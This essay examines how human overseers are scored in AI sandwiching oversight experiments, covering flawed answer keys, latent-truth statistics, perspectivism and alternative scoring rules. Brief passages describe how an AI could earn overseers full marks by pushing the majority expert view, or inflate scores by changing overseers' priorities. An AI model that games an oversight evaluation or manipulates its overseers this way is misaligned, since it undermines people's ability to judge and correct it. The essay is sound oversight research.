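A perfect overseer scores 90%, and one who is right 80% of the time scores 74%. With four options instead of two, wrong answers needn't match, so the second overseer would score slightly less, about 72.7% if wrong answers are spread evenly.

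Independent errors distort the share of the gap closed less. If non-experts are right 60% of the time, assisted non-experts 80% and experts 90%, assistance closes two-thirds of the gap. Against the faulty key, they score 58%, 74% and 82%, and the share is still two-thirds, because the key shrinks every difference by the same factor. The share stays the same only if researchers score all three groups against the same key. If they instead assume that experts would score 100%, it drops to 38%. The assumed expert figure for MMLU has a similar problem.

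Shared errors can do more harm because they can make the overseer look more accurate than they are. If e is the overseer's error rate, k is the key's error rate and s is the share of questions that both get wrong, the score on yes-or-no questions is 1 − e − k + 2s. This is higher than the overseer's accuracy, 1 − e, whenever the overseer makes more than half of the key's mistakes (s > k/2).

| Overseer's accuracy | Score if they share none of the key's errors | Score if errors are independent | Score if they share all the key's errors |
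|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 74% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |

An overseer could repeat the answer key's errors by relying on the same textbook as the person who wrote the key, or on a model that has memorised it. Gema and colleagues found that on law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, and took this as possible evidence of memorisation. A non-expert who trusted such a model would get credit for repeating the key's mistakes.

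The way researchers select questions can have the opposite effect. Phan and colleagues kept questions that leading models failed to answer, but if the writer's answer was wrong, a model that gave the right answer also counted as failing. Their filter therefore favoured questions on which the answer key was wrong and the models were right. Consistent with this, when Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or answer of some questions, models' scores on those questions rose from between 8% and 20% to between 43% and 52%. However, Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when checking and repairing the questions, so the new answer key may contain some of their errors.

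### A split with nobody mistaken

Suppose that 60% of experts answer yes to a question, 40% answer no, and neither side is mistaken. Researchers score an overseer by drawing one expert at random and checking whether the two answers match. An overseer who says yes matches 60% of the time, and one who says no matches 40% of the time, so no strategy can beat 60% without knowing which expert was drawn. If experts split this way on half the questions in a test and are unanimous on the rest, the best possible score is 80%.

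Two experts drawn at random both say yes 36% of the time and both say no 16% of the time, so they agree only 52% of the time. The best overseer, who always gives the majority answer, scores higher than this and so would seem to outperform the experts, despite knowing nothing they don't. If researchers instead used the majority answer as the key, this overseer would score 100% and the dissenting experts would score zero.

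The amount of agreement between experts is not enough to identify its cause. Two experts would also agree 52% of the time if the question had one correct answer and each independently had a 60% chance of getting it right. The HealthBench figure is ambiguous in the same way. Treating every case as having two physicians, a 22.5% rate of disagreement would result if each case had one correct verdict and each physician gave it about 87% of the time. The same rate would result if about 87% of physicians took one side of every case, the rest took the other, and nobody was wrong.

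### Estimating accuracy without a key

Statisticians have long had methods for judging experts or medical tests when no perfect reference exists. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) treated the true answer to each question as unknown and estimated it together with each expert's error rates. Their method starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each expert departs from those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the more reliable experts, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

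The weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose one expert who is right 95% of the time says yes, two who are right 60% of the time say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds for yes are 19 to 2.25, or a probability of about 89%.

It may seem odd that agreement alone can reveal accuracy, but a simple case shows how it works. Let three experts answer yes-or-no questions, with independent errors and the same accuracy whichever answer is true. For an expert with accuracy p, define c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If experts 1 and 2 agree at rate A₁₂, then 2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂, and the same holds for the other pairs. Suppose experts 1 and 2 agree on 82% of questions, and each agrees with expert 3 on 74%. The three products are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Solving for the individual values gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so the experts are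 right 90%, 90% and 80% of the time. (The equations also allow all three to be worse than chance, which researchers have to rule out on other grounds.)

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population gives three independent numbers, because the shares of the four possible combinations of results must add up to 100%. That makes six numbers for six unknowns: how common the disease is in each population, and how often each test errs on sick and on healthy people. One population would give only three numbers for five unknowns. In a sandwiching experiment, the overseer and the key could serve as the two tests, with two sets of questions that differ in how often the correct answer is yes. The method requires that each has the same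 error rates on both sets and that their errors are independent given the true answer. If the overseer and the key share misconceptions, the method will generally overestimate their accuracy.

All of these methods assume that each question has one hidden truth, and they still produce a result when a question has none. Suppose three experts never make careless errors. Two belong to one school of thought and the third to another, and the schools agree on 70% of questions. The calculation above gives the first two experts an accuracy of 100% and the third an accuracy of 70%. If the researchers had recruited one expert from the first school and two from the second, the scores would have been reversed. The method therefore can't show whether the minority is mistaken, because it assumes that someone is wrong whenever experts disagree.

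### Does one key fit the whole group?

Anthropologists faced a similar problem when they asked people about their own culture and had no answer key. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed *cultural consensus analysis*. The method tests whether a group's answers are consistent with one shared key, then estimates the key and how well each person knows it.

The model supposes that person i knows the shared answer with probability D_i and otherwise guesses among L options. Two people then give the same answer at the rate:

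D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L

After a correction for guessing, the agreement between two people i and j should equal D_i D_j. For yes-or-no questions, D is the same quantity as c in the calculation above. If there is one answer key, some pairs agree more than others only because some people know it better.

To test whether one answer key fits everyone, researchers put the corrected agreement of every pair into a table and calculate its eigenvalues, which show how much of the pattern each dimension of agreement accounts for. If one key does fit, the first dimension should dominate. The usual rule of thumb is that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and that very few people, if any, should have negative estimated knowledge. In one example, women in a Guatemalan city largely shared one set of answers about which illnesses were contagious, but not about which called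 for "hot" or "cold" remedies.

Before writing a key for a sandwiching experiment, researchers could use this test on an expert panel to check whether a single key fits badly. None of the latent-truth methods includes such a check by default. But the rule of thumb is fairly lenient. For example, a panel might have six experts from one school and four from another, with experts in the same school always agreeing. If the schools disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions, the eigenvalues are 7.2 and 2.8 (counting each expert as in perfect agreement with themselves), and the panel fails with a ratio of about 2.6. If they disagree on 20%, the eigenvalues are about 8.1 and 1.9, and the panel passes with a ratio of about 4.3. The analysis would then treat the larger school's answers as correct and rate the other four experts as less knowledgeable, even though the panel splits 60/40 on a fifth of the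 questions.

Passing the test also doesn't make the answer key true. A panel of nineteenth-century physicists might have passed easily on questions about the aether. A panel can fail for reasons unrelated to standpoint, such as unclear questions or experts who are mostly guessing. The test needs the same people to answer the same fairly long list of questions. HealthBench wasn't designed for this, since it used two physicians for most cases and different pairs for different cases.

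## What does perspectivism say about correct answers?

Most methods for scoring people without an answer key assume that each question has a hidden correct answer. *Perspectivists* question that assumption. They hold that people who label the same item differently may each be right from their own standpoint, and that researchers shouldn't merge their labels into one. Perspectivism developed mainly in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Researchers there pay *annotators* to label texts, for instance as hateful or harmless, and usually keep only the label that most annotators chose.

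If perspectivists are right about a question, a sandwiching experiment with one reference answer will mark some valid answers wrong. But perspectivists' claims vary widely in strength, and only some conflict with there being a single correct answer.

### From "crowd truth" to "human label variation"

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is an early paper that takes the boldest position, that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" and has most to do with agreement. Aroyo and Welty had asked people to name the relation that a sentence expresses between two medical terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors use in scans, to a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators said the sentence expressed a cause and others a side effect, and most experts couldn't tell which from the wording. Aroyo and Welty proposed recording how many people chose each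 relation, and called this approach *crowd truth*. The sentence is clear if everyone chooses the same relation and probably vague if they split.

This evidence is about what a sentence expresses, and no number of votes about the sentence would establish whether gadolinium causes the disease.

In 2021, Valerio Basile and several colleagues turned the idea into a programme for building and testing AI models. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) called for "data perspectivism", which replaces datasets with one official label per item with methods that incorporate annotators' different opinions. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argued that model testing should account for disagreement. They listed difficult tasks, lack of skill and cognitive biases among the causes of disagreement, which allows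 that some labels are simply wrong.

Label variation in the broad sense includes errors, but Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, reserved the term *human label variation* for plausible differences and excluded slips of attention. She avoided the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all hold. Some plausible differences come from ambiguous items or uncertain annotators, some from genuine disagreement, and some from questions with several correct options. A plausible label can still be wrong, as when two diagnoses are plausible on the same X-ray but the patient has only one of the diseases.

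Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in a paper with the same title as the 2021 one, argue that perspectivism applies even to tasks that look objective, such as medical diagnosis. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. No radiologist agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time, so an answer key based on the majority vote would have misrepresented each of them on some images.

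They also distinguished two forms of the view. *Weak perspectivism* keeps several standpoints during labelling but may combine the labels into one at the end, by a vote or a discussion. *Strong perspectivism* keeps the labels separate when researchers train or test the model. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) add to the strong form the requirement that the model's output also reflect several perspectives. A hospital that trained a model on the labels of all 13 radiologists, but had it give one diagnosis, would meet the earlier definition of strong perspectivism but not the later one.

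The weak form of perspectivism is compatible with an ordinary answer key. QuALITY's key, for example, came from a majority vote of several readers. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) criticises the weak form because voting hides valid interpretations and discarding disputed items removes much of the ambiguity of ordinary language.

### Describing views or prescribing one

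*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should decide in advance what they want from annotators. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators give their own views, and the result resembles a survey. In *prescriptive* annotation, they apply one view set out in the researchers' guidelines. A social media company needs prescriptive annotation to enforce its content policy, whatever its moderators personally think.

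To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement as a percentage and with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Instructions to the group | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9 | 0.20 |
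| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5 | 0.15 |

The group with detailed guidelines agreed because its members were applying the same rules. "Does this post break these rules?" can have a correct answer even if "Is this post hateful?" has none. High agreement among the experts who wrote an answer key may also come from shared rules, and an overseer who has never seen those rules will lose points for applying different ones.

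The rules can also be bad. Aroyo and Welty mention guidelines that told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos of the capital counted as placing her in the capital.

### Separate labels don't imply several truths

Perspectivists often combine a claim about method, that researchers shouldn't merge labels too early, with a claim about truth, that several of the answers are correct. The first claim doesn't entail the second.

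Suppose two radiologists think a lump is benign and a third thinks it is cancer. A biopsy will show who is right, but there are good reasons to keep the three opinions separate until then. The third radiologist may be right, the patient's doctor can see from the disagreement that the scan is inconclusive, and statistical methods for estimating each expert's accuracy need the individual answers. None of these reasons requires the lump to be both benign and malignant. Some of the advice from Cabitza and colleagues even presupposes a single truth. They suggest recruiting enough annotators for the majority to reach "superhuman accuracy", and a majority can be accurate only if there is a correct answer.

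The reverse inference also fails. Even if several views about hate speech are valid, a company can reasonably choose one for its policy and train its moderators to apply it.

Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, write that the idea of ground truth rests on a "positivistic fallacy" that treats disagreement as noise rather than signal. Disagreement does carry information, but this wording obscures the difference between disagreement that reflects a second valid answer and disagreement that reflects a blurred scan or a poorly trained radiologist.

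Högberg and colleagues reject the idea of the expert as an "oracle" who is always right or a "sensor" who records facts neutrally, because medical experts contradict one another and themselves. This argument, like their claim that people construct every ground truth, is about where reference answers come from and leaves open whether a correct answer exists. Either way, their recommendation to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results is useful. If an oversight method improved scores against every reasonable answer key, its success wouldn't depend on the choice of key.

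### Objections and replies

One worry is that perspectivism protects mistakes, since an annotator who misread the instructions could claim to have a different standpoint. Perspectivists reply that they exclude errors, and they have some ways of finding them. Aroyo and Welty rate annotators as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other individual. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, suggest including items so clear that no disagreement is reasonable, or checking whether people repeat their own earlier answers.

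These checks catch carelessness better than stable misconceptions, and Aroyo and Welty's test would also reject a lone expert who knew something nobody else did. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people rated which values social media posts expressed. They agreed that a post about invisible disabilities didn't express tradition, but were divided over whether it expressed humility. Epstein and colleagues regard both readings as valid. They trained a model to predict each person's ratings, and people agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with each other. Carelessness therefore doesn't fully explain the differences, but some could still come from misunderstanding the word "humility". Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, so the reply only partly succeeds.

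Another difficulty is that whoever recruits the panel may end up deciding which answers are valid. If an answer counts as valid because a panel member gave it, adding a flat-earther to a panel of geographers makes "the Earth is flat" a valid answer. Recruiting a representative panel is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that such a panel needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and mention a study that used 641 people to label 15 examples.

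Perspectivists can answer that majority voting has the same weakness, because the result depends on who votes, and that it leaves less evidence of who was outvoted. This is true, but it supports openness, not the validity of the panel's answers. A better reply is that a panel shows which views people hold, and researchers need a separate argument for which views are acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues want researchers to state these limits openly. In their example, a painting of a bird may count as "painting" or "bird" but not as "cat". Recruiting people who say "cat" wouldn't change that, because the limit depends on what the picture shows.

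Aroyo and Welty's version of perspectivism leads to relativism because it ties truth to agreement. It implies that the luminiferous aether existed until physicists changed their minds. Their own evidence also depends on facts that agreement doesn't create. They found that medical experts marked a causal relation that a sentence about haemophilia didn't state, because the experts knew it was true. This explanation requires separating what is true of the disease from what people read in the sentence. Other perspectivists can avoid relativism by saying that some questions, such as whether a comment is offensive, have no answer apart from somebody's standpoint, without making the same claim about diseases.

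Finally, most perspectivists accept that some questions plainly have one answer. Plank accepts a single ground truth for "What is the capital of Italy?" because people largely agree on the answer. Fleisig and colleagues are more cautious, because annotators have disagreed even about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". However, that dispute is about what the question means, so a clearer question could settle it.

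Khurana and colleagues offer a useful way to sort such cases. They call an input *ambiguous* if information needed to judge it is missing, and *polyphonic* if it allows several valid perspectives. Applied to health advice, this gives four kinds of question:

| | One valid view | Several valid views |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information | Is 40°C a fever? | Is this gruelling treatment worth a few more months of life? |
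| Information missing | Is this dose safe for my child? (The child's weight is unknown.) | Is this treatment worth it? (Nobody has said what it involves.) |

An overseer can ask for missing information, but it is harder to tell whether a question has several valid answers. Khurana and colleagues define questions with one valid view partly by unanimity. This is an unreliable sign, because doctors can disagree about a prognosis that has one correct answer.

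### Is the expert gap knowledge or standpoint?

The protocol from Bowman and colleagues attributes the whole difference between experts and non-experts to knowledge or skill that the non-experts lack. That is nearly right for QuALITY, where the "experts" just had more time to read. For health advice, a perspectivist would ask how much of the difference comes from values or priorities.

Experts and non-experts can also differ because they approach the task differently. The medical experts in Aroyo and Welty's study knew more than the crowd, but their knowledge sometimes led them to see relations that a sentence didn't express. On average, the crowd was about as accurate as the experts (0.81 against 0.79). If those experts had written an answer key, an overseer who correctly read the haemophilia sentence literally would have been marked wrong. Aroyo and Welty also cite a museum project in which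 only 14% of the public's tags for objects appeared in the experts' documentation. The public had presumably noticed different things, and it would be odd to attribute all of those differences to ignorance.

Medical decisions often involve missing knowledge and different priorities at once. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer can choose an aggressive treatment and live for 14 months on average, or choose comfort care and live for 9. An oncologist values a month on the treatment at 80% of a comfortable month. A non-expert overseer values it at only 50%, but wrongly believes that patients live for 24 months on the treatment. Comfort care is worth 9 comfortable months to both of them.

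| Who recommends | Months on treatment | Value of each month | Total in comfortable months | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | 14 | 0.8 | 11.2 | Treatment |
| Overseer, unassisted | 24 | 0.5 | 12 | Treatment |
| Overseer, with the right facts | 14 | 0.5 | 7 | Comfort care |

The unassisted overseer matches the oncologist by luck. If a good oversight method corrects the overseer's false belief, the overseer switches to comfort care and loses a point when scored against the oncologist's answer. A method that merely persuaded the overseer to repeat the oncologist's opinion would get full marks.

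With the correct survival times, the treatment is the better choice only for someone who values a month on it at more than 9/14, or about 64%, of a comfortable month. The oncologist is an authority on the 9 and the 14, and therefore on the 64%. Medical training doesn't qualify anybody to say on which side of that figure a patient should fall. (Real choices are less tidy than this. A patient whose grandchild is due in a year might accept almost any discomfort to be there.)

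A defender of sandwiching could reply that judging the value of a month on treatment depends partly on knowledge, not only on priorities. Oncologists have watched many people go through the treatment, and a healthy overseer may imagine it to be worse than it is. Part of the difference between 80% and 50% would then come from missing knowledge. This is a fair point, but it makes it less clear who the experts are. Fleisig and colleagues count lived experience as a form of expertise, and patients who have had the treatment know things about it that most oncologists don't.

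Fleisig and colleagues place labelling tasks on a spectrum from "expert-driven" to "democratic". They think it would be unreasonable to use people without medical training for a task that requires medical knowledge, whereas everyone's views matter when a community sets its norms. The cancer decision spans more than one point on that spectrum, so researchers could ask overseers separately how long patients survive, what the side effects are and what they would recommend. Oncologists could then supply the reference answers on survival and side effects without deciding what the patient should want.

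Researchers would have to ask these questions directly, because people's recommendations don't reliably show what they believe. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less willing to say that the outfit broke the code than that it had the features the code prohibited.

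Researchers could also estimate how much of the gap comes from knowledge by giving some non-experts the relevant facts and seeing how far their recommendations move towards the experts'. The remaining difference would come from priorities, or from skill in weighing the facts, which people can't get from a fact sheet.

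## How would overseers be scored if several answers could be right?

Researchers need a scoring rule that doesn't require a single correct answer, so that overseers aren't marked wrong merely for having different priorities from the experts. Several such rules exist, but each depends on some other assumption, such as that the experts have thought of every acceptable answer, or that overseers should split between answers in the same proportions as the experts. Which oversight method scores best can also depend on the rule.

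### One question and three oversight methods

Suppose a patient with advanced cancer separately asks ten oncologists what they would do in her place. Six would choose aggressive treatment (A), four would choose comfort care (B), and none would choose an unproven herbal remedy alone (C). Assume for now that none of the ten is mistaken.

Three groups of ten non-experts then answer the same question after consulting an AI, each group using a different oversight method. With method 1, all ten answer A. With method 2, six answer A and four answer B. With method 3, seven answer A and three answer C.

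| Scoring rule | Method 1 (10 A) | Method 2 (6 A, 4 B) | Method 3 (7 A, 3 C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority of experts | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Any answer that an expert gave | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Distance from the expert panel (0 is best) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Agreement with experts who share the overseer's values | 60% | 20–100% | 30–60% |

If only the experts' majority answer counts as correct, method 2 scores lowest, although its overseers answered exactly as the experts did. The experts would score only 60%. Method 3 scores higher than that, even though three of its overseers would take the herbal remedy. Because this rule rewards agreement with the majority, an AI can get its overseers full marks by always arguing for the most popular expert opinion, even if none of them understands why four oncologists would choose differently.

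Accepting any answer that an expert gave partly fixes this. Methods 1 and 2 both score 100%, and method 3 loses points only for the herbal remedy. But the rule can't detect one-sidedness, so an AI that talked every overseer out of comfort care would still get full marks. It also raises the expected score for picking one of the three options at random to 67%, from 33% under the majority key.

The rule also becomes more lenient as the panel grows. If each expert has a 5% chance of choosing C by accident, a panel of ten will accept C 40% of the time, and a panel of 30 will accept it 79% of the time. Researchers could require at least two of the ten experts to give an answer before they accept it. This would reduce the 40% to about 9%, but it would also reject a correct answer that only one expert gave.

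### Matching the panel's split

A distributional rule compares the proportions in the two groups. One common measure is the *total variation distance*:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of experts who gave answer i, and qᵢ is the share of overseers who gave it. The distance is 0 if the two groups give each answer in the same proportions and 1 if they have no answers in common. It equals the smallest share of overseers who would have to change their answers to match the experts' proportions.

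For method 1, the distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4 + 0) = 0.4, because four overseers would have to move from A to B. For method 3, it is ½(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3), which is also 0.4. The measure therefore gives the same score to a method that hides a reasonable option and a method that leads people to a bad one.

Some other distances do separate them. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is 0.24 bits for method 1 and 0.35 for method 3. But like total variation distance, it still treats one-sidedness as the same kind of fault as error. Suppose a fourth method produced six answers of A, three of B and one of C. Its total variation distance would be 0.1 and its Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.06 bits, both better than method 1's, even though one overseer would choose C, the herbal remedy, and none would with method 1.

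A better solution is to report both the share of overseers who gave an answer that no expert gave and the distance between the remaining overseers' answers and the panel's. Method 1 then gets 0% and 0.4, and method 3 gets 30% and 0.4.

Distances also give little weight to small minorities. If one expert in twenty holds a view, an oversight method that never leads anyone to that view loses only 0.05. Khurana and colleagues therefore list matching the frequency of opinions and representing every perspective as separate requirements for AI models. Most of the 64 papers they reviewed focused on predicting people's judgements. None tested whether a model could convey several perspectives to a user without making the answer harder to use, which would matter to an overseer who has to make a decision after reading it.

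A more basic doubt is whether overseers should divide like the experts at all, since the two groups may not have similar priorities. Suppose only three of the ten overseers cared about survival as much as the six oncologists who chose treatment did. If a perfect oversight method gave everyone the right facts, three overseers would answer A and seven B, and the method would get a distance of 0.3 even though nobody had made a mistake.

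The rule is also easy to game. A method that drew lots and told six overseers to answer A and four to answer B would get a perfect score without anyone using judgement. A sound method can also lose points by chance, because two groups of ten drawn from a population that divides 60/40 will differ by about 0.17 on average in the share answering A. Researchers therefore need to know how far two panels of experts would differ before they blame an oversight method for its distance from the experts' answers.

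### Scoring each overseer against like-minded experts

A *matched reference* is an answer from experts who share the overseer's values and differ only in what they know. Suppose six overseers in each group share the priorities of the oncologists who chose A, and four share the priorities of those who chose B. Method 1 now scores 60%, because the four overseers who care more about comfort should have answered B.

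Method 2 can score anything from 20% to 100%, depending on who gave which answer. It scores 100% if the six overseers with the first set of priorities all answered A and the other four all answered B. It scores 20% if all four who care more about comfort answered A, along with two of the others, because only those two gave the answer that matches their priorities. If the answers had nothing to do with priorities, the expected score would be 52%. The proportions of A and B are the same in every case, so a method can be at zero distance from the panel and still lead most people to a decision that doesn't suit them. Method 3 scores between 30% and 60%, since C matches nobody's priorities.

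This rule rewards an oversight method for helping people reach the conclusion they would reach if they knew what the experts know. It is the closest to Bowman and colleagues' original protocol, in which the two groups differ only in knowledge or skill. It still assumes one correct answer for each set of values, so the scoring problem returns if oncologists with the same priorities disagree.

The matched reference is only as accurate as the measure of the overseer's values. If researchers inferred an overseer's priorities from the overseer's answer, everyone who answered A or B would match. If they measured priorities after the conversation with the AI, a persuasive model could raise the score by changing what people care about. Measuring them beforehand prevents both problems, but an overseer who learns what the treatment is like and changes their priorities for good reason will be counted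 as a failure.

### First choices and acceptable answers

So far, each expert's answer has counted as the only one the expert would accept. But an oncologist who would choose treatment might find comfort care just as reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. They studied it in connection with AI judges, language models that rate other models' output in place of people. Researchers usually select a judge by its agreement with human ratings, which they usually collect by *forced choice*, where people must pick one option. The alternative is a *response set*, where people mark every option that could reasonably apply.

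Guerdan and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several options apply. For example, the ten oncologists' choices could come from six people who accept only A and four who accept only B, or from ten people who accept both, six of whom lean towards A. An overseer who answers B would have the approval of 40% of the panel in the first case and 100% in the second.

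An option can be nobody's first choice and still be acceptable to everybody. If C had been a milder course of treatment instead of a herbal remedy, the whole panel might have approved of it, and the rule that accepts any answer an expert gave would have wrongly penalised method 3. Similarly, the ten overseers who answered A with method 1 may all have understood the case for comfort care and leaned only slightly towards A, in which case the method wasn't one-sided.

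The researchers had commercial language models rate texts on 11 tasks, such as whether a summary was fluent or a comment toxic. The models differed widely in how they handled forced choices. On fluency, the chance that a model would also accept the positive rating after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Choosing a judge by its agreement with people's forced choices could therefore mean choosing the wrong one. In the final version of the study, which covered nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected this way performed up to 31% worse on practical jobs, such as filtering out toxic comments, than judges selected with response sets.

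In an earlier version with eight models, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked as the best judge of toxicity under forced choices, and Mistral Small as the second worst. Under response sets, Mistral Small ranked best, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

These results rely partly on simulation, because the datasets contained only forced choices from people. The researchers assumed how often people would have accepted a second option, trying values across the range they had measured in the models. The 31% is the worst case within that range, and real raters may be far from it. When the assumed rate was low, the best distributional measure selected judges almost as good as those selected with response sets. The gap widened once that rate reached about 20% to 30%.

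In a sandwiching experiment, each expert could mark every option they consider reasonable, known as a response set, and an overseer's score could be the share of experts who accept the overseer's answer. The test would be too easy if the experts marked nearly every option, and marking response sets takes more effort than choosing one option. Guerdan and colleagues suggest two easier alternatives. Researchers can add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. They can also collect both single choices and response sets for a small sample of items, then use that sample to correct the single-choice ratings for the rest. In the simulations, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

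### Is the overseer as good as one more expert?

Researchers sometimes want to know whether an overseer could replace a single expert, which is easier than agreeing with a whole panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure for deciding whether a language model may replace human annotators, and the procedure would work equally well for an overseer.

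The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it compares how well the model and the person left out each agree with the remaining annotators. The model's *advantage probability* over that person is the share of items on which the model does at least as well. The person's advantage probability over the model is calculated the same way, so ties count for both.

The model beats an annotator if its advantage probability is significantly higher than the annotator's minus a margin, ε. The margin accounts for people costing more than models, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

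Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six language models and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Success depended heavily on the task. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models that could process images passed on features related to colour but did poorly on shape.

Six of the ten oncologists chose A and four chose B. The test compares an overseer with each expert by how many of the other nine experts each agrees with. An overseer who answers A ties with an expert who chose A, because both agree with five of the other nine. If the expert chose B, that overseer agrees with six of the other nine and the expert with only three. An answer of A therefore does at least as well as every expert on the panel. An answer of B ties with the four experts who gave it and loses to the other six, and an answer of C loses to all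 ten. Averaged over the ten overseers in each group, the advantage probabilities are 100% for method 1, 76% for method 2 and 70% for method 3.

So the test is fairer to method 2 than the majority key is, but it still favours method 1. This holds beyond the example, because Calderon and colleagues proved that predicting the majority vote is the best possible strategy for tasks with separate categories. They also warn that a model is unlikely to pass when annotators disagree a lot. They think such failures can be useful because they may alert researchers to unclear guidelines or unsuitable annotators. For subjective tasks, they offer a variant that takes minority opinions into account.

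The test's advantage over the other rules is that an individual expert sets the standard. An overseer who scores only 60% against the majority key has still done as well as the experts if they also score 60%. The test's margin is harder to justify for oversight than for annotation. A lab that replaces annotators with a model saves money and may reasonably tolerate somewhat worse labels. When the task is to catch a dangerous mistake by an AI, the harm from missing it could far outweigh the savings on expert fees, so it would be safer to set the margin at zero.

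### Predicting what each person would answer

A matched reference depends on knowing what a particular overseer would say if they were better informed. Researchers might hope to have an AI predict this, and the Learning with Disagreements competition tests a simpler version of that ability. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's third edition, for which 15 teams submitted predictions. The organisers provided texts with separate labels from several annotators. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for a new text, and the other was to predict each annotator's label.

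For labels without an order, the organisers compared the predicted and real distributions using the *Manhattan distance*, which is twice the total variation distance. For rating scales they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also depends on how far apart the ratings are. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6, and they gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. A prediction that everyone would choose 1 would be off by 0.75, and a prediction that everyone would choose 6 would be off by 4.25.

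For individual predictions on yes-or-no labels, the error rate for one text is:

ER = 1 − (a − Σ |tₖ − pₖ|) / a

Here a is the number of annotators, tₖ is the label annotator k gave (0 or 1), and pₖ is the predicted label. The formula simplifies to Σ |tₖ − pₖ| / a, the share of annotators whose labels were predicted wrongly. The organisers then averaged this over all the texts. If five people gave the labels 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a system predicted 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, it would get the distribution exactly right but have an error rate of 80%. Method 2 has the same problem in its worst case, where it reproduces the experts' split but only 20% of overseers match the experts who share their values.

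For rating scales, the organisers divided the difference between the predicted and actual rating by the length of the scale. The table gives the best result for individual predictions on each dataset, next to a baseline that always predicts the most common label.

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Best error | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
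| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The results were much better on the two datasets with only four annotators, who each explained their labels. The three leading systems all used these explanations. On irony, only the winning system significantly outperformed the baseline, and it was still wrong about 29% of the time.

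The same three teams led both tasks, and all of them worked out the distribution from their predictions for individuals. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit. This improved its predictions considerably, while information such as age and gender made hardly any difference. Another team did find nationality and ethnicity helpful with a smaller model. This suggests that researchers building a matched reference should match overseers to experts by their earlier choices and be wary of relying on demographics alone. However, every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well the systems would predict new people, and most overseers would be new.

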